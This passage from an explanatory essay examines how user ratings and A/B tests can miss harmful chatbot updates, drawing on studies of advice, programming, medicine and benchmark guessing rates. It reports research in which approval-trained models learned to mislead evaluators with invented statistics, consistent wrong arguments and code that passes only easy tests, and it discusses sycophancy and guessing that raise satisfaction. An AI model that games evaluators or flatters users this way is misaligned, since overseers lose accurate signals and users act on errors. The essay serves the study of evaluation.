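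(1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85

0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998 = 0.00029995

(0.0002 − 0.0001)² = 0.00000001

n = 7.85 × 0.00029995 / 0.00000001 ≈ 235,000 users in each arm

A slightly different formula in Hickey and colleagues' article gives almost exactly the same number. At this size, the test has to distinguish a count of about 24 harmed people from a count of about 47.

Companies do not learn of every harm. Suppose only 1 harmed user in 100 leaves any trace the company can count, such as a complaint or a later message that mentions what happened. The recorded rates fall to 1 and 2 per million, and the formula gives 7.85 × 0.000003 / 0.000000000001, or about 23.5 million users in each arm. The test still has to distinguish about 24 recorded cases from 47, but it needs a hundred times as many users to produce them.

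| Situation | Users needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Harm rises from 1 to 2 per 10,000 and the company records every case | 235,000 |
| The same, with power raised to 95 per cent | 390,000 |
| Harm rises from 1 to only 1.5 per 10,000 | 785,000 |
| Harm rises from 1 to 2 per 10,000, but 1 per cent of users in both arms report similar trouble with other causes | 15.8 million |
| Harm rises from 1 to 2 per 10,000 and 1 harmed user in 100 leaves a trace | 23.5 million |

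The fourth row matters for any survey that asks users whether something has gone wrong in their lives, because many things go wrong for reasons unrelated to a chatbot.

The usual convention of 80 per cent statistical power may also be wrong for testing whether an update harms people. Naqvi and colleagues explain that it comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect and offered this as a reasonable default for behavioural research. A developer might well consider a missed harm more serious than a false alarm, and would then need a larger test.

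OpenAI could in principle find 47 million people for two arms, but most developers could not. Putting 23.5 million people on the worse version would also harm about 2,350 who would have been safe on the old one, compared with about 24 in the test that recorded every case. Better recording therefore saves time and lets a company stop a bad update after far fewer people are harmed.

Adding more users to a test does not help if the update changes how readily people complain. Suppose the new version harms twice as many users, but its reassuring manner halves the chance that a harmed user reports anything. Both versions then produce the same number of reports, and a test of any size will find no difference. Sycophancy could plausibly have this effect, since a user who feels understood has less reason to object.

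Ordinary ratings need much smaller samples. By the corresponding formula for averages, a company would need only about 6,200 users per arm to detect the gap of 0.05 between the two shop assistants' immediate ratings, if that gap were real. A company that compared the assistants in a large A/B test might therefore find a statistically significant difference in favor of the worse one and release it.

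### Whether the later judgement deserves more weight

Liang and colleagues treat the later rating as the better one. This is easy to accept in their shopping example, because the customer wants an 8K television both before and after the purchase and has only learned a new fact by the second rating. It is harder to accept for personal advice, because the user's wishes may change along with what they know.

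In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) discuss recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Drawing on work in AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics, they suggest that informed and considered judgements, perhaps made in retrospect, are better than immediate ones. Many people, for instance, say they watch more television than they later endorse. Stray and colleagues propose showing users a summary of their past month, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matched their goals.

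Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar argument to chatbots. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. Their example is a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. It is reasonable to reply once that the other person is probably just busy, but repeating that reply for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, even if no single answer is bad enough to earn a thumbs-down.

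Training on long-term results is difficult because an outcome may follow hundreds of replies, and nobody knows which of them mattered. Anderson and colleagues suggest three substitutes, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is to use a model that predicts how an unfinished conversation will turn out. The third is to collect real outcomes and favor the conversations that people regret less. They would first use voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later for evaluation, and would train on them only once researchers had validated them. They also ask providers to repeat well-being evaluations after every major update, which would help to catch regressions.

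Anderson and colleagues discuss the objection that follow-up answers may be biased, sparse and peculiar to one kind of problem. Later judgements can also be wrong for reasons that a larger sample would not correct, such as luck. If a chatbot advises people to put their savings into a single company and the share price doubles, they will rate the advice highly, though it was reckless. In an A/B test during a rising market, the version that gave riskier advice would look better.

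Ratings can also depend on when users give them. A woman who leaves an unhappy marriage on a chatbot's advice may regret it after two weeks and be grateful after a year, while a pleasant effect can fade within a month as people get used to it. The formula for utility avoids this problem by adding up every step, but users answer a survey on a single day.

The most serious difficulty for welcomed harm is that a conversation with the chatbot can change the preferences by which the user judges it, whereas Liang and colleagues' formula holds those preferences fixed. The man who stopped answering his sister's calls has since heard nothing to change his mind, so his hindsight rating would be as misleading as his first. Only evidence from a source other than him and the chatbot, perhaps his sister, could correct it.

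Some critics object on principle that an adult who asks for comfort and receives a challenge may fairly reply that nobody asked the chatbot to decide what was good for them. Developers who train for well-being also have to choose a definition of it, and people disagree about the definition. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the mode, know its purpose, receive a short reason whenever the chatbot disagrees, and be able to overrule the chatbot. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also point out that companies already shape users' lives by training for engagement, and that nobody checks the long-term results.

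Letting users choose whether to turn on a mode that challenges them answers much of the objection that it is paternalistic, but it weakens the protection. The people who turn it on are likely to be those who already suspect they need it. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is revealing the secrets of the universe has little reason to ask for a more sceptical version.

The objection is weaker when later judgements are used to compare two versions before release. Nobody in the test has to accept unwanted advice, and the company learns which version people later regret. The company must still choose one version for everybody, and some users will get a chatbot they like less, as many did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. But choosing by thumbs ratings also imposes a decision on people, including the tenant, who would have chosen differently after reading the landlord's letter.

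## Experiments on wrong answers that users rate highly

Outside the simulated shop, a few teams have measured how often people approve of wrong answers, using questions the researchers already knew the answers to.

### A livelier adviser with worse advice

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) tested a financial adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 64 people. The adviser asked about each person's investment preferences and then gave guidance on stocks. In one comparison, with 31 participants, it had either an extroverted or a conscientious persona. Agreement with an expert's ranking of the stocks, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.122 with the extroverted one.

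Participants were nevertheless keener to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 on average) and trusted it more emotionally. The researchers also reported higher satisfaction, but chance could explain the gap in overall satisfaction scores (5.58 against 5.27, p = 0.18). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that worse advice pleases people more, and better evidence that people could not tell the difference, since advice about half as close to the expert's did not lower their satisfaction. The averages are rough because there were only 31 participants, but a developer who saw only satisfaction and willingness to return would have had no reason to reject the extroverted version.

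### Errors that programmers overlook

Programmers should be harder to fool than novice investors, because they can run the code they receive, while a novice investor has no quick way to check a ranking of stocks.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* using the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They gave it 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with a mix of popular and obscure, old and new questions. They then compared each reply, sentence by sentence, with the answer marked as accepted on the site. They found that 52 per cent of ChatGPT's replies contained incorrect information and 77 per cent were wordier than necessary.

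Twelve programmers then compared some of these replies with the human answers. They could search the documentation, and all of them ran some of the code. Even so, they failed to recognise a wrong answer 39 per cent of the time. Seven said ChatGPT's logical and thorough explanations had persuaded them.

The programmers preferred the human answer 65 per cent of the time and rated it more correct on average than ChatGPT's, 4.41 against 3.21. This is the experiment's best evidence for user ratings, because it shows that people who miss two errors in five can still, on average, identify the better source. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77 per cent of the time. They also had a good answer to compare it with, which someone who asks a chatbot a question usually lacks.

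The replies were convincing partly because their faults were not obvious. Although 98 per cent of ChatGPT's code followed the grammar of its programming language, much of it used faulty logic or called other software incorrectly. The wording was also reassuring. In a further comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote more formally and analytically than people did, and warned less about the side effects of a solution. It used phrases such as "this will certainly fix it".

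Readers can judge an answer's fluency, length and confidence just by reading it, but to check whether it is correct they have to open another program, find the manual or ask someone who knows. Sharma and colleagues found in interviews that people under time pressure skip this work, so a quick rating mostly reflects the qualities that are visible in the text. The programmers' scores fit this explanation. They rated ChatGPT's replies about as highly as the human ones for comprehensiveness (3.98 against 3.89), which can be judged by reading.

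### When training makes errors harder to see

The programmers in Kabir's study judged a single model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares a model before and after training, which is more useful to a developer approving an update.

The researchers used two kinds of task. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program to solve a puzzle. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models to earn approval, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. One version of the reading model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. The programming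 model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests that came with each puzzle, because a pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Training raised approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the models were right.

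| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column matters most for A/B tests because it shows how much training can lower the chance that people object to an error. At the programming rates, evaluators would reject 704 of every 1,000 wrong programs from the original model and 521 of every 1,000 from the trained one. An updated model could therefore write 35 per cent more wrong programs without getting more rejections.

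The evaluators took care over their work. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgements, and the evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. But training had changed the answers in ways that made errors harder to catch. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics that readers found authoritative. The programs became more tangled, so students who could no longer follow the logic relied on running tests, which the wrong programs passed. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program was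 also wrong but easier to catch, though it passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

The programming reward arguably made this result almost inevitable, since a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. This objection is weaker for the Chatbot Arena votes, which resemble the side-by-side comparisons that companies collect from their users. The researchers also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the approval signal, not reinforcement learning itself.

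### Whether newer models are different

Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and today's leading chatbots answer most of these questions correctly. Fewer errors mean less harm from each conversation, but users may miss a larger share of the errors that remain, because a chatbot that writes better may make errors that are harder to see. People may also check less once a chatbot has been right for months.

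Tests from 2026 show that a new model can still be more accurate but less polished than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on long office projects involving thousands of files. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra's analysis was better but its presentation was worse, and that Sol still led every competitor on presentation. Astra was also much less likely to guess at facts it did not know. Someone who judged the two mainly by appearance could easily have chosen Sol.

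The firm also found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, had gained two points on its general intelligence index but lost fourteen on a test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often than the previous version. Missing facts are especially easy to overlook, since nothing on the page gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer. These are benchmark scores, not user ratings, so they show that current models still make errors users could overlook, but not how often users do.

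### Guessing as an invisible regression

A chatbot that does not know something can admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this choice with questions on subjects including law, health, business and engineering. There are 3,000 of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the model must write its own answer to each. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

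guessing rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59 per cent means the model gave a wrong answer to 59 in every 100 of those questions. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate excludes them.

| Model | Published | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |
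| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

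The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The net score and the guessing rate together show how many right and wrong answers a user would see. If a is the share of correct answers and h the guessing rate, the net score is a − h(1 − a), so a = (net score + h) / (1 + h). Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which gives (0.48 + 0.50) / 1.50, or about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones in every 100. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, which gives about 59 right and 5 wrong. Claude gives more right answers, but it is also wrong more than three times as often. A user who couldn't check the answers would see that Claude answered 83 questions and Gemini 63, and might well think Claude was better.

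Suppose an update makes a chatbot guess more often without changing what it knows. The chatbot answers 650 of every 1,000 factual questions correctly, and its guessing rate rises from 11 per cent, the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, to 59 per cent, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Assume also that users believe 39 per cent of its wrong answers, as the programmers did, and that no user is satisfied when it admits it doesn't know.

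| Per 1,000 factual questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 650 | 650 |
| Wrong answers | 39 | 207 |
| Wrong answers the user believes | 15 | 81 |
| Questions left unanswered | 311 | 143 |
| Answers that satisfy the user | 665 | 731 |

Errors increase fivefold, and satisfaction rises by nearly seven percentage points. The net effect on goodwill depends on how much users resent the errors they catch. The gain would disappear if each caught error lost the new version about two-thirds as much goodwill as a satisfying answer earns. There would also be no gain if users caught every error. Guessing seems more likely to produce a net gain in medicine or law, where few users can check the answers.

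Real updates usually change knowledge and guessing together, which makes the regression even harder to see. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more than Gemini 4 Argon did but has the highest net score of any model on the test. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5, which then led the firm's overall index, had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent, but a guessing rate of 86 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all the questions.

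Even a dedicated test can leave a developer unsure whether its models are guessing more or less. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51 per cent in September, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent in November comes from the new set of questions, so the rise from 51 per cent does not show that OpenAI's models had started guessing more. The test also measures recall, and a chatbot that can look things up may guess less in ordinary use.

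### When users do notice

People catch errors that take little effort to find, like a program that crashes or an argument that contradicts its own conclusion. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the untrained model made many of them. Its wrong programs typically failed the first test that a student wrote.

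The evidence that knowing a subject helps people spot wrong answers is less clear than one would expect. Six of the twelve programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise, but there was no statistically significant link between knowing a topic and spotting a wrong answer about it. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, an expert who skims may do no better than a novice who runs the code, and the readers who accepted invented statistics were experienced readers with the passage in front of them. They had only three minutes, but that is probably longer than most people spend before pressing thumbs up.

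For a developer, a rise in ratings confined to answers that users cannot check should arouse some suspicion.

### Expert audits and automatic checks

An audit measures errors without relying on users to notice them. The developer draws a random sample of answers from each version and asks specialists, with reference works and enough time, to mark the errors. By the formula for comparing two proportions, with the usual 80 per cent power, specialists would need to check about 56 answers from each version to detect the rise from 39 to 207 errors per 1,000 in the example above. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5 to 6 per cent, would take about 8,200 answers from each version, or some 2,700 hours of work in total at ten minutes an answer.

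Specialists also disagree. When two members of Kabir and colleagues' team independently labelled a first batch of twenty ChatGPT answers, their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They had to review the conflicts and tighten their definitions before continuing. Wen and colleagues point out that persuasive wrong answers can mislead developers too, so a developer's quick look at a few examples is no substitute for an audit. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, groups of three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers.

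Tests by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45 per cent of the cases examined, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Readers who ask for a summary because they have not seen the original article cannot easily notice such errors.

Automatic checks cost less and can run on every candidate version. A bank of questions with known answers would reveal the rise in guessing that ratings reward. Checking documents against their sources can catch errors in otherwise excellent work. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, work that meets every other criterion receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Developers' published scores are less stable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported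 that OpenAI had improved some of GPT-6 Astra's published results and kept changing others after the launch.

Some automatic checks work only on the errors their designers had in mind. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had caught deliberately planted faults in another model almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 per cent where guessing scores 50, but it did little better than chance on programs written by a model that had learned to mislead by seeking approval. Fact checks are also limited. A checker who has the tenant's contract can confirm that it requires two months' notice, but can't look up whether she should move out.

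## What happens when people act on chatbot advice

Experts can check whether advice was accurate, but finding out what it led to requires following users, which researchers have seldom done. The symptom-checking studies covered by the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* largely measured what people intended to do, not whether they took the advice or went to a doctor. One exception is the work of Cotte and colleagues, which Cheng (2026) summarises in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*. They looked at both patients' intentions and the care they sought after using an AI symptom checker, and concluded that the checker reduced uncertainty and encouraged more appropriate use of health services.

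### A trial with a second interview

The largest trial of everyday advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*) recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about their situation, and then talked for 20 minutes to the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the flattering updates of early 2025.

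The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed their problem with a chatbot whose instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The ninth group discussed a hobby.

Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked people what they had done. In the eight advice groups, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group. People with very serious problems were less likely to follow it, but 62 per cent still did. An AI model scored the stakes of the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. Higher stakes made no reliable difference to whether people followed the advice, and even at the high end more than 60 per cent said they had. Developers therefore can't count on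 users to be more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences.

The trial provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice because a second AI model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without that filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. If people followed such messages as readily as other messages, about 7 in every 1,000 users would have acted on one after a single short conversation.

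Right after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on well-being than people who had discussed a hobby. By the second interview the gap had closed, and both groups were roughly back to their starting levels. A developer who looked only at the first measurement would have concluded, apparently wrongly, that talking about problems leaves people worse off.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that about 6 to 8 per cent of people in every group had worsened on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety. Without the hobby group for comparison, this worsening could easily have looked like harm from the advice. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. By the formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a rise from 6 to 8 per cent takes about 2,550 people in each group. The nine groups had about 250 people each, enough to detect a rise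 from 6 to roughly 13 per cent.

All of these results are self-reported. Nobody checked whether participants had really spoken to their managers or started running, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the 75.6 per cent, since the wish to please should be similar in both, although the hobby chatbot also gave less advice to follow. Luettgau and colleagues also could not randomise who followed the advice. People who followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale, but so did people who followed tips about their hobbies, perhaps because people who act on suggestions are simply more inclined to feel better.

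The three variations in the chatbot's instructions resemble the prompt changes that companies test. Only the personal details reliably changed what people did, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. They also slightly improved well-being at the second interview. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them. This is only a correlation, but if flattery causes the difference, a sycophantic update would make users more likely to act on the chatbot's mistakes.

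### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Most people consult a chatbot more than once. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile drawn from a survey for another, and no personal information for a third.

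How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, changed mainly with repeated use rather than with personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice. Seeking advice from the chatbot also affected how willing people said they were to ask other people.

An A/B test would miss any effect of repeated use itself, because users of both the old and new versions would show it. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they could not fully separate the effects of the conversations from those of answering daily questionnaires. They also excluded anyone who missed a session, which would remove people who had tired of the chatbot or disliked its advice.

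In an earlier pilot with 119 people, the team read the conversations and unexpectedly found that the model sometimes escalated the emotion in them. They rewrote the model's instructions before the main study.

### The chatbot alone and the person using it

Medical questions suit this kind of research because doctors can agree in advance on what a patient should do. Bean, Payne and colleagues relied on such agreement in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose one of five actions ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used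 whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The three models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Yet participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, so thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings would have made the chatbot's help look like an improvement.

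Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out necessary details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they also suggested wrong ones, and users were poor at choosing between them. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

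The participants were not ill, and a frightened person might describe a headache more or less carefully than they did. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with simulated patients, but these did better than the people and predicted their results poorly, which is a reason for caution about the simulated users that OpenAI now uses in its release checks.

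Newer models do better on written cases, though how much better depends on the test. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blamed the test format, which made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask clarifying questions. They tested five newer models on an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could reply in ordinary prose.

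Across the 17 scenarios, however, the five models still judged urgency correctly only 70 per cent of the time when given realistic messages, which the researchers had written themselves. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. A later comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, also tested the models without patients. It put GPT-5.5 ahead of two other models on respiratory questions, but all three still made major safety errors.

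Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with symptoms of their own. It recruited users of the Fitbit app, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation with one of five versions of an assistant built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before settling on possible causes. These four were on average 28 per cent more accurate than the user-led version. The assistant was counted as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the person later reported from a clinician. The chatbot's design may therefore explain much of the gap that Bean and colleagues found. The study does not show whether anyone's health improved.

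### A poisoning that reached a journal

The outcome of one piece of chatbot advice became public because a patient's doctors wrote it up. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood tests appeared to show a very high chloride level. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

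The doctors consulted poison control specialists and concluded that the most likely cause was bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century. By their own account, they suspected bromism before they knew of the exposure, though Psychiatric Times (2025) suggests that the laboratory results pointed to it only afterwards. As the man recovered, he explained that he had been worried about table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had decided to cut out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

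The doctors did not have the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not check what it had told him. They judged from the dates that he had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may have seen a similar answer, or he may have misread advice that the doctors thought was probably about cleaning products.

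The case report appeared on 5 August 2025, after OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the successor to both models, at least five times. Even a perfectly accurate report would have come too late to stop a bad update. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the site by pointing to terms stating that the company's services are not for diagnosing or treating illness. The company also said that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the man's question to four current chatbots in October 2026. None suggested bromide, and he was more concerned about what their answers left out.

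A single case cannot show how often such harm occurs. We know of this one only because the man became ill enough to need a hospital, his blood tests were odd enough to prompt a call to specialists, he recovered enough to talk, he mentioned ChatGPT, and his doctors thought the case worth publishing.

### Where outcomes get lost

Most bad outcomes are less dramatic and drop out of sight earlier.

| What prevents the developer from learning | Example |
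|---|---|
| The harm has not yet appeared | For weeks, the man on bromide may have felt well |
| The user blames something else | He suspected his neighbour |
| The user is in no state to report it | He was hallucinating in a psychiatric ward |
| The user tells someone else | He told his doctors; the tenant who lost part of her deposit argues with her landlord |
| The user does not return | She is annoyed and switches to another chatbot |
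| The user returns but does not mention it | She asks for a recipe |
| The user mentions it, but nobody connects it with the earlier answer | She complains in a new conversation, after an update |

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose half of harmed users connect the harm with the chatbot's advice, a fifth of those tell the chatbot, and the company recognises one in ten of those messages as a report of harm. Then the company recognises reports of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of harms. At that rate, the hypothetical A/B test for rare harms would have to be a hundred times larger. Users who come back with the same problem provide another sign of harm, even if they don't complain.

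### Asking later

A company could instead have the chatbot remind users of the topic some weeks after a conversation and ask, "Did this work?" The tenant would probably say no, which the company couldn't have learned from her thumbs-up. Asking would reach people who blame the advice but would never think to complain, and it would link each answer to a particular conversation and chatbot version.

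The right time to ask users how advice turned out depends on the advice. Two weeks after her chat, the tenant would say that everything was fine, because the landlord would not write for another month. The man on bromide might have said at two weeks that his new diet was going well, but by three months he was in hospital. No single delay suits advice about both recipes and pensions, so a company would have to choose the delay by topic or ask more than once.

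The wording of the question matters too, because "Did this work?" asks for an opinion and so misses harms that users don't notice or that they welcome. Questions about facts are more useful because someone else can judge the answers. Breda and colleagues asked users at the end of the conversation what a clinician had diagnosed, and sent a notification two weeks later to ask those who had not yet seen one. They could then compare the diagnosis with the assistant's suggestions, whatever the user thought of them. This comparison isn't possible for people who never saw a doctor, because they have no diagnosis to report.

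Of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation, only 1,228, or 9 per cent, reported a diagnosis. The others may have recovered, not seen a doctor, or ignored the notification. Breda and colleagues found that the two groups were similar in age, weight, gender and type of illness. This is reassuring, but it cannot show whether the assistant was equally accurate for both groups.

Harmed people may answer a follow-up question at a different rate from everyone else, which researchers call non-response bias. Suppose two versions of a chatbot have 100,000 users each, the old version harms 1,000 and the new one 2,000, and 10 per cent of unharmed users answer.

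| Share of harmed users who answer | Harm reported, old version | Harm reported, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on both versions | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% on both versions | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 20% on both versions | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 5% on the old version, 2.5% on the new | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the first three rows, the company may misjudge the level of harm, but it still sees that harm has doubled. In the last row, it doesn't see the increase. This could happen if people harmed by the new version were more likely to delete the app, since an in-app notification reaches only people who still have it. They might also be more embarrassed, or still believe the advice was good.

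A high response rate limits the error that missing replies can cause. Luettgau and colleagues reached about 95 per cent of their participants a second time, partly by raising the pay from at least £12 an hour to £18. The true share who followed the advice would therefore lie between about 72 per cent, if every missing person had ignored it, and 77 per cent, if every one had followed it. If only 9 per cent had replied and 2 per cent of those had reported harm, the same calculation would put the true rate of harm anywhere from 0.2 to 91 per cent.

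Developers could learn more by interviewing a small, paid random sample of users than by sending everyone a notification. At £18 an hour, a five-minute interview costs £1.50. Detecting a rise in a harm from 5 to 6 per cent takes about 8,200 interviews per version, or £24,600 for both. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would cost about £705,000 if nobody reported the same trouble for other reasons. If 1 per cent of people did, it would cost about £47 million.

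## Harm to people outside the conversation

Interviews with users would still leave out people who never used the chatbot. If a man stopped answering his sister's calls on a chatbot's advice, researchers could ask him how the advice turned out, this month or next year, and never hear from her. Economists call harm like hers an externality because it falls on someone outside the exchange, like factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing.

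### Why the user may like what hurts someone else

Even a perfect hindsight rating has this gap, because Liang and colleagues' formula for utility counts only how things go for the user. Another person's loss affects the rating only if the user notices it and minds:

rating = u − a × c

Here u is the answer's value to the user, c is how much the user thinks it harms the other person, and a, between 0 and 1, is how much the user cares about that harm. Suppose the chatbot can tell the brother that the remark was an insult, which is worth 3 to him and harms his sister by 5, or suggest that he ask her what she meant, which is worth 1 to him and does her no harm. If he knows how much the first answer would harm her and cares half as much as she does, he rates it 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 and prefers the second. But the first answer also changes his opinion of her. Once he believes she deserves the silence,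 a falls to 0 and he rates that answer 3. He now prefers it, even though it leaves the two of them worse off by 2 in total and the second answer would have left them better off by 1.

Harm to other people can distort an A/B test even when it records more than ratings. If the sister uses the same chatbot, she is probably on the old version, since most users stay on it during a trial. Her bad month then counts against the old version. Statisticians call this interference between the groups, and it could make an update look good partly because its users were treating other people worse.

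### How often chatbots side with the user

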